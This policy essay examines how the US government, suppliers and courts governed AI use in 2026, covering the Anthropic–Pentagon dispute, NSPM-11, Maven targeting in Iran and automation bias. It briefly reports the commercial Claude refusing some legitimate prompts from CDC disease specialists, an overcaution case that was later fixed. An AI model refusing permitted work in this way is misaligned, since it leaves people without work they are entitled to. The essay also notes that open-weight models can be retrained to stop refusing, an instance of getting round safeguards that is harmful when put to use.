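The strategy also addresses the lack of advance testing by calling for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators test a tool while using it, report problems within days and receive a better version. Software companies work this way, and the method suits models that change every month.

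### Whether testing has kept up

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers and that it cannot test a generative model once and then deploy it forever. But they argue that it has not developed the staff, policies and testing capacity that wide use requires. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity.

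They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status. The missed deadline suggests that orders to move fast cannot make up for a lack of people and infrastructure, but it does not show that the department fielded anything unsafe.

To show that AI is unreliable, Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, depending on the model. Models have improved greatly since then, so those rates are a poor guide to the models on GenAI.mil today. The larger point still holds, because a model that is excellent at one task may be poor at another, and only testing it on that task will reveal this. Without such tests, Kane and Chaudhry expect some operators to trust fluent recommendations too much and others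 to stop using the system.

Their criticism of NSPM-11 is partly wrong. They write that it named no office responsible for assurance and mandated the deployment of new models within a month, but the one-month deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy. NSPM-11 also gives named officials 120 days to produce standard test methods and a joint strategy for risk management and assurance. However, it does not assign an office to test each model before use, and its computing plans and reliability research depend on available funding, so they are right that nobody is clearly responsible for assurance.

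Other new bodies have similar problems. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with a report due in January 2027, but gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed.

The two views conflict more over the use of force than over office work. Testing a system in use is reasonable when a mistake wastes an hour and somebody is likely to notice it. It is a poor way to discover that a model confuses two kinds of building in images used to plan a strike. Holding a commander responsible for the system's errors does not solve this, because the commander still cannot foresee errors that nobody has looked for.

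Elected and appointed civilians chose to delegate widely and can reverse that choice, so the arrangement meets the basic condition for civilian control. The main thing they lack is information about how well the tools work for each purpose. They had no standard way to find this out when they chose to delegate, and under the present timetable they will not have the first required assessments until 2028.

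### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has begun to return some decisions about drones and robots to central control. In mid-2026 Hegseth put uncrewed systems under one manager who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that normally directs operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace.

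Hegseth justified the new command by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is to have some of the powers of a military service, which would help it introduce robotic systems across the force.

A combatant command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill would permit one for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the committee's summary. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Pentagon memo of 30 November under which the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not arrive. Under the memo, the department is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command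 is to begin limited operations by 1 October.

The command would centralize the building, buying and supply of uncrewed systems. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable ones in large numbers, and does not include approving their use in particular attacks. Senior review under Directive 3000.09 would still apply to new autonomous weapons, and other commanders would presumably still decide when to use them. If the command succeeds, there will be far more such weapons to approve and decisions to make about using them. The millions of people who use GenAI.mil would remain outside the command's remit.

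## Setting the terms on which companies and the public use AI

Most people who use AI are outside government, and no official approves what they do with it. By October 2025, OpenAI counted 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, several hundred times as many as have ever used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. The company that supplies the AI sets the terms for these users and can often withdraw its permission. Suppliers set terms for governments too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon went to court in 2026 over two such terms, disputing whether a supplier may refuse a use that the government considers lawful.

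### From a model's release to an agent's actions

The supplier decides first whether to release a model, and to whom. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work rather than for general use. The supplier also writes the rules that every customer must accept.

Suppose an insurer then pays for access to a model and builds a claims assistant on it. The insurer adds its own instructions and chooses which staff may use the assistant. A claims handler decides to try it on a particular file. If the handler connects it to an email account and the payments system, the assistant can act as an agent that reads a complaint, checks the policy and sends a refund. The customer's bank receives a payment from the insurer and cannot tell whether a person or a program decided to make it.

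Nobody reviews the whole chain. The supplier does not know the insurer's refund policy, and the insurer cannot see how the supplier trained the model. As with the agents on GenAI.mil, the handler decides once to connect the accounts, and that decision covers every later refund.

Suppliers enforce their rules in several ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. The training and the software work even if the user has never read the policy.

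They can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's disease specialists because of Anthropic's general rules for the public. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

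A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also close an account. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. The ban came after the thefts, and a banned user can open an account under another name or go to another supplier. Closing an account is therefore a weaker control than withholding a nuclear code, which prevents even the first use.

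### What European law requires of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns legal duties to two parties in this chain, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as the insurer does. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so consumers don't have a deployer's duties under the Act.

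The Act's duties are heaviest for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it appears to present a serious risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

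A company can move from one role to the other. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a purpose that its developer did not intend. This rule puts responsibility on whoever made the choice that created the risk. A manager who thinks the company is only buying software may therefore be taking on a provider's obligations.

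The Act also bans a few uses outright, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Suppliers and customers cannot agree between themselves to allow these uses. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon even if both had been European.

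### When nobody can withdraw permission

The supplier of an open-weight model makes its last effective decision when it publishes the model. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and sue an identifiable user who breaks it. It cannot cut off a user by closing an account, because running a downloaded copy doesn't require one. Taking the files off its website doesn't affect copies people already have, and a user with enough skill can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests.

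The EU AI Act exempts the providers of many open-source models from some paperwork, but not the providers of the most capable ones. Deployers that use an open-weight model for a high-risk purpose still have duties under the Act. Governments can also prosecute people for what they do with a model. These controls depend on finding the user, whereas a supplier that hosts its model can cut off an account without knowing who is behind it.

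This loss of control has an advantage for a defence ministry, because the developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that the ministry runs on its own computers, though it cannot switch off an enemy's copy either.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

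In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff to read, and use AI to combine them into a profile of each person.

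According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the limits would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice. The two sides were fighting over who would decide what was allowed if the department later changed its mind, or if its lawyers took a narrower view of what counts as illegal surveillance.

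### How Anthropic became a "supply chain risk"

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of instead invoking the Defense Production Act, a law for securing industrial supplies in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

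Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider boycott.

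Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. Department rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions, and that it had grown hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

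Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." If Michael believed that Anthropic might sabotage American forces, it is hard to see why he was still trying to buy from it. The email is more consistent with the government wanting the product and using the designation to get better terms.

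More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two statutes that different courts review, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures before it on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

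Judge Rita Lin issued the California court's final ruling on 27 August. A panel of the appeals court ruled two to one on 25 September.

| Question | California court | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
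| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes, it concerns sabotage and subversion | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, Anthropic's public criticism | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Could Anthropic answer in time? | No, it needed a chance before the government acted | Yes, a chance afterwards was enough |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition. But the rulings conflict directly over motive. Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to the memorandum's repeated complaints about publicity. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but found that it did not cause the exclusion.

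The courts also viewed the technical risk differently. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not alter a copy of Claude Gov, shut it down or see what users asked it once the copy was running on Pentagon systems. By the summer, the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could shut the model down remotely. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivering it.

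The appeals court accepted this argument. The majority wrote that Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department would depend on any AI supplier in this way, especially since it wants to be able to field new models within 30 days of release. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings users cannot readily inspect.

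NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. If they are right, the Pentagon should worry just as much about a supplier that accepts all its terms. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" can still deliver a faulty or compromised model, and only testing could reveal the problem.

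Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She read the 2018 law as targeting deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

### Where the case stood in late 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases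 are weak evidence for a prediction, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

The designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. In practice, the situation is largely unchanged since April, when the two courts had issued their first conflicting orders and MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

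### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This rule also covers companies' work as subcontractors. An agency may grant exceptions of up to one year for relationships it needs for national security, but its head must personally report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

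The first clause is about capability. According to the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already complied with most of it, because the Pentagon had the model on its own systems and Anthropic could not interfere. A model that runs on the supplier's computers would be much harder to reconcile with the clause, because the supplier can usually cut off access. Agencies would have to move such a model onto government systems or find a contract term strong enough to stop the supplier from cutting them off.

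The clause may also forbid usage limits, but this is less clear. A contract that prohibits mass surveillance does not disable anything, but a lawyer could argue that it gives the supplier a way to "prevent use". *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the memorandum in its introduction as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. Officials may apply it that way, but the text does not go that far. A single refusal also would not seem to count as repeatedly limiting use.

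The penalty could in principle also apply to a supplier that repeatedly helped an agency break surveillance law, because the memorandum's policies include a ban on unlawful surveillance. But that agency's own head would have to end the contract, which makes the penalty unlikely in practice.

### Whether a supplier's limit is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation rests on the sound principle of civilian control, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not an elected official. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical concern that a military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. Lawfare, in an early analysis of the dispute, also accepted that Claude raised some reliability concerns from the government's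 perspective.

Michael's strongest evidence was his account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. That would involve a private executive in a military decision, perhaps during an attack, and a government would have good reason to reject it. But the call would have been a way to relax a ban, and the Pentagon could have declined the offer or bought another model. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

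Anthropic could not veto a decision, in the sense of stopping it from taking effect, because its limits on military use were "purely contractual" and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Its refusal also did not keep the Pentagon from either use. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed.

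A usage limit would become a veto in practice if one supplier's model were far better than any other, if every supplier imposed the same limit, or if changing suppliers took longer than a crisis allowed. The last is the most realistic. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that an armed force cannot immediately replace a model it has built into its work.

NSPM-11 deals with this sensibly by telling agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. An armed force with two working alternatives can let a supplier keep its limits and use another model. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer similarly said that a government that did not trust Claude could decide not to buy it. The government's lawyer answered that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government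 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Fear of new limits is a reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon had to label the old one a security threat.

The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because other contractors might still build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely without examining every such use. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already cover risky subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem.

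### Whether a seller may set such terms

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Both sides could therefore end the relationship in the ordinary way. If the government can punish a company for leaving, the company's consent to the next contract means little. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act raised the same problem more directly, though he never carried it out and no court ruled on it.

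Anthropic's two kinds of argument are not equally good grounds for a supplier to set limits. A manufacturer that warns a product will fail under a certain load usually knows more than the buyer. Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare is a warning of this kind. Testing can support or refute it, and it should no longer apply once a better model passes the tests. The Pentagon might still decide to accept the risk, but it would be foolish to ignore the warning.

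The argument from democratic values is different, because knowing how to build a model gives a company no special standing to decide how a democracy should balance security and privacy. Amodei wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and Anthropic said that giving up its limits would erode its founding purpose. Many citizens may share that view of mass surveillance. A company may decline to take part, as a citizen may, but its refusal cannot settle the question for anyone else.

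A supplier's terms also give the public little protection. The company can change them in a private negotiation, as Anthropic did when it dropped most of its restrictions, and competitors can offer to do what it refuses to do. Suppliers can prevent mass surveillance only if every capable supplier refuses to support it, including the developers of open-weight models, who cannot control how their models are used after release.

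### How these limits differ from a coded lock

Anthropic's limits resembled a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, only in restricting what a military can do with something it already has. The lock physically prevents use, but Anthropic had only a promise. The lock also helps civilian leaders control soldiers, whereas Anthropic's limits applied to the leaders themselves.

That second difference explains why the administration reacted so strongly. American nuclear controls restrain the armed forces well but hardly restrain the president. Anthropic tried to supply some of that missing restraint for AI by forbidding a use that the president might order. It had no public authority to do so, just as General Mark Milley had none when he asked officers to call him if Trump ordered a nuclear strike.

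Building the limits into the model, so that it refused the forbidden tasks, would make them more like a lock. Anthropic could do this through training, and the government came to fear that it would. But the company would then control the lock. For a lock to serve civilian control, public officials would have to hold the code, and if the aim were to restrain the executive, at least one of those officials would have to be outside it.

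### Whether Congress should decide

Congress has the authority that Anthropic lacks. In his half of the assessment of NSPM-11, Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, says Congress should decide which contested uses are allowed, rather than leaving it to the company, the courts or the executive's own reading of "lawful". He wants lawmakers to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into defence and intelligence legislation.

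The court cases show why such a law would help. Lin and the appeals judges had to apply statutes that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. Neither statute covers whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, so a final ruling for either side would not settle that question. "All lawful uses" protects only as much as the law does, and the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that the executive can rewrite or waive.

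A statute would bind every agency whichever model it used, including an open-weight one, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Suppliers would also have less reason to write their own limits, and the government would have less reason to see those limits as a challenge. The European Union's short list of banned uses shows that a legislature can set such rules for civilian AI, though the list does not cover military uses.

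Surveillance of Americans is a better subject for an early law than autonomous weapons, because Congress has regulated surveillance for decades and a limit on it would not interfere with a commander in battle. A law that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it might forbid a ship's defensive gun, and a president could object, as with bills on nuclear first use, that Congress was interfering with the commander in chief. Lawmakers have at least begun to address weapons, since the defence bills Congress was considering in 2026 deal with human judgment over them.

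Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the assessment, reports growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets, a problem that better drafting cannot solve. Courts and inspectors could still enforce a statute, unlike a supplier's usage policy, but they would first need to know that someone had broken it. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the evidence of a forbidden use would probably be in the Pentagon's own records.

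## Keeping human approval real when uses are many

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons both assume that a person who decides on an attack exercises judgment. But an armed force can obey a rule that "a human decides" without anyone exercising judgment. An officer who approves every target a system proposes, without checking any, obeys the rule but leaves the choice to the system.

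The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put this kind of rule under unusual strain. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history.

### How software proposed targets in Iran

American forces relied on Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which the data company Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on a single map. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, was already feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the box, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from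 the same screen.

Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Claude and the system together to list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, rank them by importance and get a new list within minutes of a damage report. According to press reports relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Maven also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

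Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an interface that coordinates Maven's other models and does not recommend targets itself. The difference matters more to whoever has to test the software than to the officer, who sees a ranked list either way.

Defense One describes a process in which several people handle a target before a strike. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for the units. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always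 make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

### How much time each target could have had

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people on duty around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target, and a second check of every target would have halved that.

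Twenty people is a plausible number to try. According to CSIS, an American corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 used roughly 20 people to match the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. But those 20 did all the targeting work, so they would have had only part of their time for review.

The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. The pace could also go much higher. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a recent book on Maven, give a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

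| Targets per day | One reviewer | Twenty reviewers | Twenty reviewers, two checks per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 342 (38-day average) | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

These averages assume that staff reviewed each target on the day of the strike. They probably reviewed many of the first day's targets beforehand, because planners build target databases before a war. Early review gives staff more time, but not for targets found during the fighting. A site can also change between approval and attack, or may have changed before anyone reviewed it, as apparently happened with a school in Minab that was once part of a military base.

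The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, how long they took or how many proposals they rejected. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures how long a person looked at a target. His count of more than 50,000 Maven users doesn't show how many people reviewed targets, because it covers everyone from troops at the front to the president.

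RUSI concludes that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear", and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The arithmetic therefore does not prove that officers approved targets without properly checking them. With enough staff and preparation, they may have checked each one, but outsiders cannot tell.

A similar dispute over Israel's war in Gaza remains unresolved for the same reason. In 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target from an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and said its systems aid human analysis. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, the Israeli military has not documented its procedure well enough to withstand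 an independent review, even if its account is right.

### What experiments show about deference to machines

Shortage of time is only part of the problem. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that an officer can keep formal authority while software narrows the choice by selecting and ordering the facts the officer sees. People also question the system less as it proves fast and usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

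Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people defer to AI advice about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images marked as friend or enemy. One image then came back without its mark, and they had to say which it was. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. They had no way to look up the right answer, which makes deferring to a confident adviser more understandable. An officer who can't see the original evidence is in much the same position.

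Expertise and training do not remove the effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half saw suggestions without errors, and the other half saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the doctors knew how to spot such mistakes and were free to ignore the advice. Those who saw no errors scored 84.9%, and those who saw errors scored 73.3%.

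*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a military task, identifying aircraft. They received advice from a human or an AI system and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course would. However, the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

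The participants in these three studies were not security professionals. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found less alarming results when they gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock system that recommended where to go. The officers accepted advice that agreed with their own professional judgment rather than following the system blindly, and its explanations did not make them trust it more. Experienced reviewers may therefore catch a bizarre recommendation but miss a plausible one, such as a wrong target that looks military, which is the kind of error they most need to catch.

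*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, claims that automation bias and short decision windows "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. They show that bad advice makes people's decisions worse, but how much worse depends on the task and on what the person already knows. None of them tested trained targeting staff at work.

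Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge the guilt of fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI system. The system's wrong answers impaired people's judgments more when they saw those answers before forming their own view. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to have a reviewer look at the imagery and record a judgment before the software shows its ranking. Doing so uses up some of the time that the software saves.

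### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September, five witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and a governance institute.

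The five witnesses could explain why human approval might fail, but none of them spoke for the Pentagon or Palantir, which have the staffing figures and are the only organizations that could show whether it had failed.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three decisions that armed forces now make with AI's help: what to target, what kind of force to use, and how much weight to give likely civilian harm. An officer who approves a strike makes all three at once. A record of only the approval would not show whether the officer considered civilian harm or simply accepted the software's estimate.

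The House committee's version of the next defence bill would extend the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive to mission planning and target selection. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* calls this a "big change". Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the attention from Congress but find important gaps in the protection of civilians.

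### Rushed nuclear decisions and the time AI saves

A defender of AI targeting could reply that nuclear control is not a good example of deliberation. A president responding to a missile attack might have less than ten minutes to choose from options that planners had written, so Annett and Giordano's worry about framing applies to the president too.

The reply is fair, and it is a reason not to treat one person's approval as sufficient in any setting. But a nuclear decision would come once, in a conference of senior people who all knew how grave it was, and the president could choose to wait. A targeting officer may approve hundreds of strikes in a week, and people learn from that repetition that the machine is usually right.

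The better argument for AI is that it can give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, software that halved the collecting would free almost five of every ten hours an analyst worked. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it.

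Commanders can choose to use the time AI saves to study each target for longer or to strike more targets with fewer people. The corps used 20 people to match the output of 2,000, while Central Command advertises its gain in speed. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is possible, but the published evidence measures output and includes little data on errors.

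### Approval before use and audit afterwards

In a hypothetical example of ordinary AI use, an organization's staff use AI 20 million times a week, and one use in a million is a serious misuse, such as an unlawful search of someone's records. That makes 20 serious misuses a week.

Approving every use in advance would be impractical on a platform like GenAI.mil, because at a minute per use it would take more than 8,000 full-time reviewers. If there were 20 misuses a week, reviewers who caught 90% of them would let through two. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention and caught only 10% would let through 18, and would cost just as much to employ.

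Auditing a random 1% of uses afterwards takes far fewer reviewers. Checking those 200,000 uses a week would take about 83 people working full-time. Even if they recognized every misuse they saw, they would find on average one serious misuse every five weeks, out of the 100 that happened in that time.

An audit also comes too late to prevent the misuse it finds. It can deter deliberate misuse, but only weakly at these odds, and it cannot deter honest mistakes. In Feaver's model, a person who has a 1% chance of being caught, and is certain to be punished if caught, will hold back only if the punishment is more than 100 times the gain.

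Random audits are good at finding common faults. If the AI got a date wrong in one use out of 100, the weekly sample would contain about 2,000 examples of the error, more than enough to trace the cause and fix it for everyone. Such audits are often all an organization needs for routine office work, where most mistakes are small and reversible.

Audits depend on records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the US defence department, when pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. Auditors also need evidence from outside the system. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may judge a strike's effects using the same data that led them to order it, which would make an original error look like a success.

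### Choosing which uses to review

In targeted review, people read the uses most likely to be harmful. Suppose software in the same organization flags one use in 1,000, and the flagged uses include 16 of the week's 20 misuses. Reviewers would read 20,000 cases, a tenth as many as in the random audit, and could find 80 times as many misuses. If the software held each flagged use until someone had read it, reviewers could also prevent those misuses.

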